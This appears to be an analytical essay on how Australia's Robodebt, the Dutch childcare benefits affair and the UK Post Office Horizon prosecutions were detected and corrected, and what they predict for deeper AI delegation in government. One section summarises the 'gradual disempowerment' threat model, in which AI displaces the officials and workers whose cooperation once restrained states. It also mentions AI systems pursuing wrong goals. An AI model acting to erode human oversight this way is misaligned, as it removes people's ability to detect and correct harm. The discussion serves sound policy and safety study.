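# What administrative automation scandals predict about correction under deeper AI delegation

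## The three scandals in outline and how to time a correction

In public administration, automated decision-making means that a computer system makes an official decision about a person, or determines most of its content. Governments have used it for decades to calculate taxes, pensions and benefits. Three serious failures have become standard references: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the British Post Office prosecutions. In each country, officials pursued many people for money they did not owe or crimes they had not committed, and the truth eventually came out.

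People now also cite the cases in arguments about artificial intelligence. Public bodies are starting to delegate tasks that staff used to do to AI systems, and delegation deepens as people do or check fewer of the steps. One can read the scandals as proof that democracies find and reverse this sort of harm. One can also read them as a warning, because correction took years and may have depended on people who knew the work well enough to see that the computer was wrong, and further automation removes such people. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how long each correction took and which part of it was slow.

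Under Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services spread the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over fortnights and demanded money back from benefit recipients whose averaged income looked too high. *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for a public inquiry, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, puts the number of people at more than 600,000. The scheme collapsed when the government conceded in court that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government then refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, according to the royal commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

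The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar explains in a University of Amsterdam interview that parents who could not fully prove they had paid for childcare had to return the whole benefit. The authority used a risk model to select claims for its staff to examine. The highest administrative court eventually abandoned its strict reading of the law, and the government resigned after a parliamentary committee condemned the practice.

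In Britain, the state-owned Post Office relied on Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that reported nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts. By Ng's count, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 subpostmasters, the people who run its branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The Amsterdam interview puts the number of prosecutions in the thousands, which may include people who paid without going to court. A group of subpostmasters won a civil case, appeal judges began to quash convictions, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

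None of the three used today's general-purpose AI models, which read documents, write text and carry out tasks. Robodebt was a calculation rule that a clerk could have applied by hand. Horizon was bookkeeping software, and Richard Moorhead, a law professor who advised on compensation for the subpostmasters, says in the same interview that the case was about a malfunctioning accounting system rather than AI. The Dutch affair comes closest. Its self-learning risk model adjusted its scoring from past cases, and van Domselaar calls it AI and says it discriminated. But the model only selected people for scrutiny. The ruinous demands came from officials applying a strict legal rule, and van Domselaar herself thinks similar problems could have arisen without AI.

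### Three lags

The time a correction takes can be divided into three lags. The *warning lag* runs from a system's first use to the first documented warning that its results are wrong or unlawful. If someone gave that warning before launch, the warning lag is zero. The *response lag* runs from that first warning until the authorities stopped the system or the practice. The *redress lag* runs from the stop until most of those harmed have got their money back or had their names cleared. The threshold is most rather than all because a few victims will have died or moved away, so the lag might otherwise never end.

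A single figure for "time to correction" doesn't show where the delay occurred. Suppose three cities each install software to calculate housing benefit, each program underpays some tenants, and each city takes ten years from launch to correct most of the underpayments.

| Invented city | Warning lag | Response lag | Redress lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 7 years | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
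| Brough | 6 months | 7 years 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| Colne | 1 year | 1 year | 8 years | 10 years |

In Ashby nobody noticed the fault for seven years, so the city needed better testing, or staff who still knew how to work out a claim by hand. Better testing would have done almost nothing for Brough, where a caseworker reported the fault within six months and her managers ignored her. Brough lacked anyone who could make them act. Colne switched its program off after two years, then spent eight more finding the tenants and paying them. The damage also differed, because the programs in Ashby and Brough underpaid people for eight years and Colne's for two.

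Robodebt shows how many people can be harmed during the response lag. In its reply to the royal commission, the Australian Government pointed out that the scheme had targeted most of its victims after early 2017. The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent by then. The ministers who wrote the reply were attacking their predecessors, but the count comes from an exhibit before the commission.

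The accuracy of the lags depends on which records are available. Lawyers in Australia's Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The public learned of this only in 2022, through the commission's hearings. Until then, an outsider would have dated the first warning to the complaints of late 2016 and attributed the earlier months to ignorance. Where nobody has had the power to demand the files, the warning lag therefore probably looks longer than it was and the response lag shorter. A long response lag does not by itself prove bad faith, since the first warning may have been tentative, as the 2014 advice was.

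### Four things called correction

Correction can mean stopping a system, repaying its victims, holding officials responsible or preventing a repeat, and a government can do one without the others. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a page from the agency that took over the department's work, describes Australia's inquiry, class action and refunds as separate processes.

A refund returns what the state took but does not compensate a person who lost a home or a marriage in the meantime. SBS reported that the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a compensation scheme for Robodebt would be too complex to set up and urged higher welfare payments instead. At least one welfare group replied that the victims still needed compensation. In the Post Office case, Moorhead complained years after the subpostmasters' victory in court that not all the victims had been compensated.

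Holding officials responsible took longer still in Australia. Holmes put her recommended referrals in a sealed chapter in 2023. In March 2026, more than six years after the government stopped using averaging, the national anti-corruption commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for criminal prosecution.

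Preventing a repeat has no completion date. The Australian Government says the commission's recommendations are mainly meant to strengthen the public service and the bodies that oversee it, but Holmes warned that their effect would depend on "the will of the government of the day". Van Domselaar said she had seen reports and recommendations in the Netherlands but no fundamental change, and that new cases with similar problems had already reached the courts.

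The three lags measure only how long it took to stop the errors and repay the money. Some of the disagreement over whether democracies "corrected" these errors is probably about what the word means, since some people are thinking of the refunds and others of the officials who kept their pensions.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

How soon anyone hears a warning depends on how a government looks for mistakes. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In police-patrol oversight, a legislature routinely inspects what officials do. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules, rights and places to complain, then waits for affected people or interest groups to report problems.

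Critics had accused the United States Congress of neglecting oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it preferred, for good reasons, to respond to complaints ("fire alarms") rather than search for problems itself ("patrols"). A patrol takes up time on conduct that has upset nobody. An alarm leaves the searching to people with a grievance, and the politician who responds earns their gratitude. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that patrols are mundane while fire alarms attract headlines, and cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina on how little electoral reward members get for the work. The distinction between the two methods has lasted, but the model is too neat as a prediction, since Congress also carries out a great deal of oversight that no complaint has prompted.

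Welfare administration relies mostly on alarms, for understandable reasons. A benefits office makes an enormous number of small decisions, and often only the recipient knows the facts that would show a decision is wrong, such as their earnings in a particular fortnight. Checking also takes staff time. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand; Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 from three financial years. Auditors do sample benefit payments, but they tend to look for lost public money, and a wrongly collected debt appears in the accounts as money gained.

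Relying on complaints works only if people can tell when a decision is wrong and have the means to contest it. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and its staff had left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Even so, a witness quoted in InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) said that social security complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman almost doubled between October and December 2016, just after the full launch. The same witness said that welfare recipients lacked the means to take a case to a tribunal or the Federal Court.

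Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to the two methods in *Learning from Oversight* because scholars still disagreed over whether oversight could protect legislators from officials who know more than they do. A complaint protects legislators only if they have some reason to believe it, and people whom the state has just accused of cheating start at a disadvantage. Moorhead says that others at first treated the subpostmasters as people complaining about something they had done wrong.

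The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that Australia consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. Such monitoring would be a police patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, so it would not depend on the standing of the victims.

### What ombudsmen, tribunals and inquiries can compel

Holmes wrote that the ineffectiveness of Australia's checks and balances was disheartening, and she named the Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal among them. Such bodies were ineffective partly because of the limits on their powers.

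The National Audit Office (2005), which audits public spending in Britain, said that officials draw a key distinction between complaints and appeals. Broadly, a complaint concerns how an office has treated someone and may end up with an ombudsman, while an appeal concerns whether the decision was right and goes to a tribunal. Someone who cannot understand a computer-generated debt has grounds for both, and may well not know which to try first.

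An *ombudsman* is an independent public officer who investigates complaints about government bodies. Ombudsmen can usually ask for documents and publish their findings, but in most systems they can only recommend a remedy. CASCAIDr's *Ombudsman route for complaints* (2017) explains that in English local government, complainants must first give the authority a reasonable chance to respond. The local Ombudsman's *New benefits and taxation decisions* reports that the office turned away a man who disputed a housing benefit overpayment, because he could have appealed to a tribunal and had missed the usual twelve-month limit. In another case, the council agreed to pay the complainant £275, and the ombudsman recommended that it also put things right for people who had never complained. This ability to help people beyond the single case is the office's great advantage, provided the public body cooperates.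 Australia's Ombudsman twice questioned whether averaging was lawful, and both times the departments persuaded him not to press the point. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended a statutory duty on department heads to use their best endeavours to assist him.

An *administrative tribunal* has the opposite strengths. It decides appeals against individual official decisions and can set a decision aside without the department's agreement, but its order covers only the person who appealed. In the Netherlands, administrative courts do this work. Several members of the Australian tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and the department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It was supposed to either pay due regard to such rulings or appeal against them, and it did neither. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions,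 people who later received demands could not find out that others had already won. A higher court can declare the practice itself unlawful if a case reaches it before the government settles.

Neither institution was much help to subpostmasters. The Post Office claimed shortfalls from them under their contracts and brought prosecutions in the criminal courts, so they had to defend themselves in court against evidence from a system they could not inspect.

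A *public inquiry* with statutory powers, which Australia calls a royal commission, can compel far more evidence than an ombudsman or a tribunal can. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says it issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents in response, and heard 115 witnesses. It could not order a refund, convict anyone or change the law. A government has to appoint such an inquiry and set its terms, and governments rarely choose to have their own conduct examined. Australia appointed the Robodebt commission in August 2022, after an election had changed the government and almost three years after the averaging had stopped.

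## Three views of what the scandals predict

People draw three main lessons from the scandals. On the *self-correction view*, democracy worked, though slowly, because the public found out about the serious harm officials had done, and governments stopped it and paid compensation. On the *human-dependence view*, correction came late and happened only because people in and around these systems still understood the work, so handing more of that work to computers would delay or prevent the next correction. On the *policy-failure view*, bad law and bad politics caused the harm, and the scandals are weak evidence about AI.

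Most of the arguments behind these views come from writers who had something else in mind. Only a few have studied the scandals themselves.

### Democracies correct themselves

In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued that democracies govern rather badly from day to day. Voters often choose mediocre officials, laws change constantly, and governments start projects they never finish. But he admired the Americans' ability to make mistakes and then repair them. No official held power for long, and few had interests so different from the majority's that a bad policy could last. Tocqueville thought this ability depended on a people being educated enough to learn from a bad result and surviving it. He thought many nations might perish before they discovered their mistakes.

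By that standard the scandals look like ordinary democratic mistakes. They ruined families, but Australia, the Netherlands and Britain could still hold elections, hear lawsuits and pass laws, and between them they used all three to correct the mistakes. The harm may not have been repairable for the victims, since a wrongly convicted person recovers less easily than the country does.

The British political theorist David Runciman took up Tocqueville's idea in *The Confidence Trap* (2013), which follows established democracies through seven crises between 1918 and 2008. He found them poor at seeing a crisis coming but good at getting out of one, because they keep trying things and can replace their leaders without a revolution. The trap is that people who have come through several crises trust that they will come through the next, and so feel little urgency about fixing the causes. Applied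 to the scandals, Runciman's argument supports only half of the optimistic reading, because it implies that governments will eventually stop and pay but then make much the same mistake again. The argument may not apply to them at all, since Runciman wrote about wars, depressions and financial crashes, which frighten everyone. A benefits error that harms a minority may never create the kind of emergency in which democracies improvise best.

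Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case that institutions can handle AI, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes but left people in charge. A new AI method affects the public only after someone builds a product with it and an organisation adopts that product. Both steps take time, and regulators, managers and users can intervene at each.

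As evidence that the steps are slow, Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these still use decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, since complicated models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. They describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a prediction would be too late to help.

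That argument is not very reassuring about Robodebt, because an agency that is wary of complicated models can still do a lot of damage with one as simple as dividing a year's income by 26.

The more relevant part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about what to do once something has gone wrong. They borrow a list of four ways to govern a new technology from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. Two of these, risk analysis and precaution, come before any harm. Liability comes after it, and resilience mostly does too. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to work out in advance, so they favour resilience, which they define as "taking actions now to improve our ability to deal with unexpected developments". Their suggestions include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support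 for a free press. Most of these would shorten the warning lag or the response lag, but they would not stop officials from making the original error.

The two authors cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of institutions learning. Automated trading probably played a part in this sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. The authors' counterexample is social media. They argue that regulators have been slow to act on it mainly because its harms are hard to trace to a product, whereas when a car fails, people usually know that it failed and who made it.

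Automated welfare falls between social media and the share-price crash. Anyone with the payslips and the rules can show that a particular debt is wrong, so tracing the cause is easier than it is with social media. But the agency notifies each household by private letter, so each recipient sees one possible mistake and only the agency can see the pattern. A share-price crash is visible to everyone within minutes, which may be why the repair was comparatively quick.

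Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the distance between an AI capability and its effect on society gives people "many points of leverage for shaping those impacts". They also conceded that they should have recommended resilience more clearly for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Several hundred thousand small debts could fairly be called a diffuse harm. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had been surprised that they barely discussed self-improving AI. They replied that self-improvement would not remove the most important limits, because many of those lie outside the AI system.

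The reply depends on those outside limits working. In all three scandals, the organisation using the system was also the one resisting correction, so the limits had to come from courts, journalists and legislators. The guide is cautious about institutional reform, noting that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous costs of failing to modernise are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also call their position a prescription as much as a prediction. A slow correction would therefore not refute them, since they could say it shows where to reform. This makes their view harder to test against the scandals than it first appears.

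The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that the public would resist *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesised process in which people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces the human work those institutions relied on. He objects that proponents of the hypothesis describe only feedback that worsens this loss and leave out feedback that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

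Jedlička does not discuss the scandals, and his examples fit them only loosely. The weavers worked side by side and could all see the loom. People who received a Robodebt letter or had an unexplained shortfall often believed they were the only ones, and some were ashamed. He also admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Following his argument, one way to tell the views apart is to ask whether correction began when the victims found each other.

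Jedlička also concedes that it would be survivorship bias, the error of studying only the survivors, to conclude that societies will always escape technological traps because they often have. The same bias affects anyone who reasons from Robodebt, the Dutch affair and the Post Office, since people know about these cases because someone exposed them. An automated error that nobody found would not be on the list, however many people it harmed. The three scandals show that democracies can find this kind of harm, but not how often they do.

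The most direct support for the self-correction view comes from *Robodebt*, by the American public administration scholar Don Moynihan. He notes that the Robodebt scheme became a political burden for the party that ran it and that the benefits affair brought down the Dutch government. "The public really, really does not like governments using automated systems to punish them," he writes. If voters punish such failures, politicians have a reason to avoid the next one. But Moynihan's main point is that politicians underestimate this risk, and a penalty they do not expect does not deter them. The penalty may even delay correction once the system is running, because policymakers, he says, will sometimes keep a failed system rather than admit responsibility for it.

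### Correction depended on people whom delegation removes

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the broadest argument on the other side. It argues that "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities can undermine human influence over large-scale systems" such as the economy, culture and the state, and that this can happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

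1. Governments answer to voters, but they also need people for practical reasons. They tax workers, recruit soldiers and employ officials. This gives them a reason to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and content, whatever the constitution says.
2. The same need restrains those at the top. A policy takes effect only if thousands of clerks, police officers and judges go along with it, and some of them will object, leak documents or drag their feet.
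3. AI can do more and more of this work, often at lower cost. Governments will want to use it to save money, to improve services and to keep up with rival states.
4. As they do so, they can collect more of their revenue from companies that run AI and less from wages. They can also carry out decisions without the cooperation of so many people.
5. Citizens can still vote, protest and sue, but a government loses less by ignoring them. Surveillance makes protest easier to contain, and administration may become too complicated for people to follow or challenge.
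6. People who have lost their economic importance have less money and organisation with which to defend their political rights. Each loss makes the next more likely, and no single step is alarming enough to provoke a fight.

The argument assumes that governments have treated citizens well partly because they needed them. Some who share this outlook add that liberal democracy spread around the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated and enfranchised their people grew richer and built stronger armies. That reading of history is contestable, and the argument as a whole is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements.

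*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, accepts much of this view. It agrees that states may lose their reason to put citizens' interests first once citizens' labour has no economic value, but objects that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would keep their power unless the AI systems pursued the wrong goals. The objection matters a great deal if the worry is about humanity as a whole, but much less to benefit recipients and subpostmasters, who were never among the leaders and would be no better protected if those leaders stayed in control.

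Jedlička's objection that people would resist applies to the later steps. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it, since they expect AI-assisted security forces to keep a revolt in check, though Jedlička complains that they barely develop the point. The scandals cannot settle this disagreement, because the governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Britain depended on taxpayers and human officials throughout. The scandals test only the second step, the claim that people inside an institution restrain it. If people failed to do so even when human staff were plentiful, delegating their work to AI would remove less of a check than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

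In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), published years before the Dutch benefits affair became public, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this brake might wear out. They studied how Dutch agencies awarded student grants and handled traffic fines. They began with the street-level bureaucrat, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for the caseworker, teacher or police officer who meets the public and decides how a general rule applies to a particular person. Later, in what Bovens and Zouridis called a screen-level bureaucracy, caseworkers still met the public but entered the facts into software that narrowed their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions about it.

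Bovens and Zouridis saw some benefit in this change, because a caseworker with wide discretion can be lazy or prejudiced, while software treats similar cases the same way. But they worried that discretion had moved to programmers and policy staff, whom nobody was used to supervising. These people now settled, once and for everybody, questions that caseworkers used to settle for one person at a time. People whose circumstances the designers had not foreseen risked rigid treatment.

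The most important consequence for the warning lag is that a strange case no longer reaches someone who might recognize it as strange. The designer sees rules, and the helpdesk worker hears from one upset caller at a time. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about lawful, fairly successful systems, so the claim that the change they described hid serious errors is a further inference.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation undermines due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something from them. A computer-generated notice may give no usable reason for the decision. The official who hears the appeal may defer to the computer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output against other evidence. Citron also argued that programmers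 may unintentionally change a legal rule when they translate it into code, and so make new law without any of the procedures for making law.

Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. It denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast cancer by applying financial limits that were not in any law.

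Citron thought the damage was avoidable. She wanted systems to record the rules and facts behind each decision, agencies to test their software against sample cases, and hearing officers to learn how computers fail and to explain in detail any reliance on them. American courts decide how much procedure to require partly by weighing its cost against its value in preventing errors. She argued that they should be readier to require corrections to code, because extra care by human caseworkers costs money in every case, while correcting a line of code costs money once and protects everyone the rule affects. On this account, automation makes unusually quick and complete correction possible, provided that someone finds the error and has the power to insist on fixing it.

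Georgia van Toorn and Terry Carney use the phrase "algorithmic grey holes" for what happens without that power. They adapt it from the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, who used "grey hole" for an area where legal controls exist but constrain officials so little that they can do much as they please. Carney himself ruled against Robodebt debts as a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The department obeyed such rulings only case by case, which fits the description well.

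Moynihan makes the human-dependence argument about Robodebt. Governments buy automated systems partly to save on staff, he says, so they are especially tempted to do without feedback from staff. A department that cuts off caseworkers' feedback loses the chance to correct itself in small steps and tends to carry on until the whole system collapses, doing great harm to everyone involved. He therefore recommends keeping people in the process who can warn of failures.

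Moynihan's account also contains the best objection to that recommendation. Frontline staff warned about Robodebt, but their superiors dismissed them, and Moynihan says the failure was preventable if policymakers had listened. Employing knowledgeable people is therefore not enough, and the human-dependence view has to make the narrower claim that such people are necessary for correction, even if they can go unheard for years. That claim could still be true, because a court or an inquiry may later rely on a written warning that managers ignored, and nobody will write that warning if no staff understand the system.

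In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the Robodebt royal commission as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. They write about AI agents, systems that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. They argue that courts answer legal questions about such systems slowly and after the event, while the systems keep acting. As a technical remedy, they propose a register that ties every AI system to a legally responsible person, and software that checks the agent's acts against the applicable rules as they happen. This would shorten the response lag if the rules in the software were right. Under Robodebt, however, the department's rule was itself unlawful, and software that enforced the department's reading of the law would have approved every debt.

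### Law and politics did the harm

Paul Henman, an Australian sociologist who studies computers in welfare administration, stated the policy-failure view in his title *Why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*. A simple way to test the claim is to ask how much of the harm would have happened without the computer.

A department could have run much of Robodebt on paper forms. People in government decided to treat an average as proof of what somebody earned in a given fortnight, although departmental lawyers had already doubted that this was lawful. They also decided that recipients should have to disprove the debt. As Moynihan describes it, the scheme treated a failure to respond as acceptance, and clicking "Next" at the bottom of a long web page counted as admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it.

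Moynihan traces such choices to what he calls *clawback logic*, the drive to recover money the state believes it wrongly paid. The Australian government hoped to save A$4.77 billion, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, wanted to be a "strong welfare cop". Success meant gross savings, so a wrong debt counted in the scheme's favour if somebody paid it. Moynihan expects trouble wherever this logic overrides other values, because governments have unusual powers to collect what they think people owe them. They can cut future benefits, take tax refunds and bring in private debt collectors, with or without an algorithm.

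In the Netherlands, the central decision was a legal one, to demand that parents with incomplete proof repay everything. Van Domselaar similarly doubts that the harm required AI. In Britain, people at the Post Office chose to prosecute.

But the Post Office case also weakens the argument. Horizon's errors produced false shortfalls, and without them there would have been no missing money to prosecute anyone for. Without automation, the Dutch authorities would have had one fewer way to select families for scrutiny, and most Robodebt cases would not have been raised, since staff working by hand had reviewed only a small fraction as many. The claim that law and politics did the harm is therefore closest to the truth about the Dutch repayment rule, fairly convincing about Robodebt's method, and only partly true of the Post Office.

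A second gap in the policy-failure argument is that it mostly addresses what caused an error rather than what delayed its correction. A minister can order an unlawful policy for purely political reasons, and automation can still make it harder for anyone to see that the policy is unlawful. Politics could therefore have started the harm while the loss of human contact prolonged it.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the policy-failure view when they say they expect the most important social harms of AI to come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, "with AI merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities". If they are right, the lessons of the scandals do apply to AI, because amplification matters a good deal when the practice being amplified is claiming unlawful debts.

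### Where the views part

Tocqueville, Runciman, Bovens and Zouridis, and Citron all wrote before most of these events became public, and Kulveit and colleagues argue about states in general. Their arguments are useful as predictions because none of these writers fitted them to known outcomes. Moynihan, Henman, Carney, van Domselaar and Moorhead know the scandals far better, but they wrote knowing the outcomes. The disagreements among all these writers rest on five questions of fact.

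1. *How long were the lags?* Anyone who says that democracies correct themselves should expect the response lag to be short once good evidence was available. On the human-dependence view, the first warnings should come early, from people who knew the work, and the warning lag should grow in systems with fewer such people. If policy was the problem, the response lag should end when an election, a court case or a change of minister makes the policy too expensive to defend. A lag is only long or short by comparison, so the answer also depends on how quickly governments correct errors that involve no computer.

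2. *Who raised the alarm?* Delegation removes caseworkers, but it does not remove victims, reporters or judges. If outsiders found the errors without help from inside, correction should survive a good deal of further automation. If they succeeded only because a caseworker leaked a document or an engineer explained a fault, it is more fragile. The first person to notice and the first person with the power to stop the system may well have been different people, and a history that credits only one of them will favour one view by accident.

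3. *Did automation delay the correction?* Henman's position is safest if comparable errors by human officials lasted just as long. Citron's work points both ways, since software can hide a wrong rule and also lets an agency correct it for everyone at once.

4. *Do institutions learn?* Narayanan and Kapoor need the answer to be yes, at least sometimes, because resilience means getting better at handling harm. Runciman would expect each recovery to breed complacency. The test is whether these countries, and others that watched them, caught their next errors sooner. New guidelines and apologies are poor evidence of this, since a government can issue both without changing how it handles a complaint.

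5. *What does AI change?* On the policy-failure view it changes mainly the scale. Kulveit and colleagues think it removes the people whose cooperation a government used to need, including those who check other people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI can also help defenders, as it already does in finding security flaws in software, and an auditor might use it to search millions of benefit decisions for a pattern that no caseworker would see. That would be a police patrol at a price governments could afford. It would still need somebody who could tell whether the auditing system was right, and somebody with a reason to act on what it found.

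## How Robodebt was exposed and stopped

### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when their earnings are low. The Department of Human Services used *income averaging*, which spreads employer-reported pay evenly over fortnights and so ignores when the person earned it.

Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings, so she is entitled to all of the benefit she receives. But her employer has told the tax office only that she earned A$26,000 during the year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 of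 income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rates, which are simplified here. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and the department withholds 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore lose A$450 and receive A$150. The woman received A$600, so the department calculates that it overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. It could then add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, and bill her for A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

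Every figure the department holds about her is correct. If her employer had supplied the dates of the job, the same calculation would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight up to December and nothing afterwards, and shown no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging over a whole year is accurate only for people with steady pay, and few of them claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the method for the royal commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

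Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reprints the royal commission's overview of the old procedure. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient the total income her employer had reported and left her to prove it wrong. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department had advised people on its website to keep them for only six months.

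The woman in the example could end up with a debt in several ways. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, the department averaged her income. If her employer had gone out of business, she might be unable to get the payslips. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the department averaged the figure without warning her. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so officials could expect to average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

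According to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, his report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, but because staff checked cases by hand, the department could investigate only the 20,000 that looked most serious. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. But large-scale averaging had begun in July 2015, when staff started applying it by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies while programmers were still building the software.

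### Five years of warnings

The overview on barnoldlaw covers most of the warnings that officials and ministers received. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy and law, received the first before the scheme existed.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they knew | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers in Social Services | The law required the use of actual fortnightly income | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
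| From 2016 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including Terry Carney in 2017 | An average could not by itself prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases and appealed none |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, the #NotMyDebt campaign and journalists | Particular debts were demonstrably wrong | Ministers attacked the critics; Human Services changed the online system |
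| December 2016 | Australian Council of Social Service, representing welfare groups | Averaging gave wrong figures, and some people had never heard from the department | The scheme continued |
| February 2017 | Colleen Taylor, compliance officer | Staff no longer established what people had earned | The head of Human Services passed her email to the area responsible |
| April 2017 | Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn | Letters were unclear and recipients struggled to find evidence | Human Services made improvements, and ministers cited his report in the scheme's defence |
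| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The law did not permit averaging | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor lawyers, in the Masterton case | The debt had no basis in statute | Human Services recalculated the debt as zero and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | The government settled the Amato case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

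The lawyers worded their 2014 advice cautiously, but a former director at Social Services understood it as a clear no, telling the royal commission that it was "black and white", SBS reported. In February 2015, Human Services sent the minister, Scott Morrison, a brief noting Social Services' view that the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes to the law.

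By 3 March, officials had responded to the lawyers' objection to averaging by leaving any mention of it out of their draft for Cabinet, which claimed that no legislation was required. The royal commission pointed out that the honest course would have involved asking Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and Parliament might well have refused.

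Taylor, who worked in Queensland, had seen a change in how the department's staff assessed income. In her email to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, she called it "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She feared that others were misleading Campbell, and alleged that the department was in effect stealing from its customers. The Northern Daily Leader reported Campbell's testimony that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to the "relevant line area" rather than to the department's lawyers. Taylor retired that July. Her warning is good evidence that someone familiar with the earlier way of working could recognise what was wrong with its replacement.

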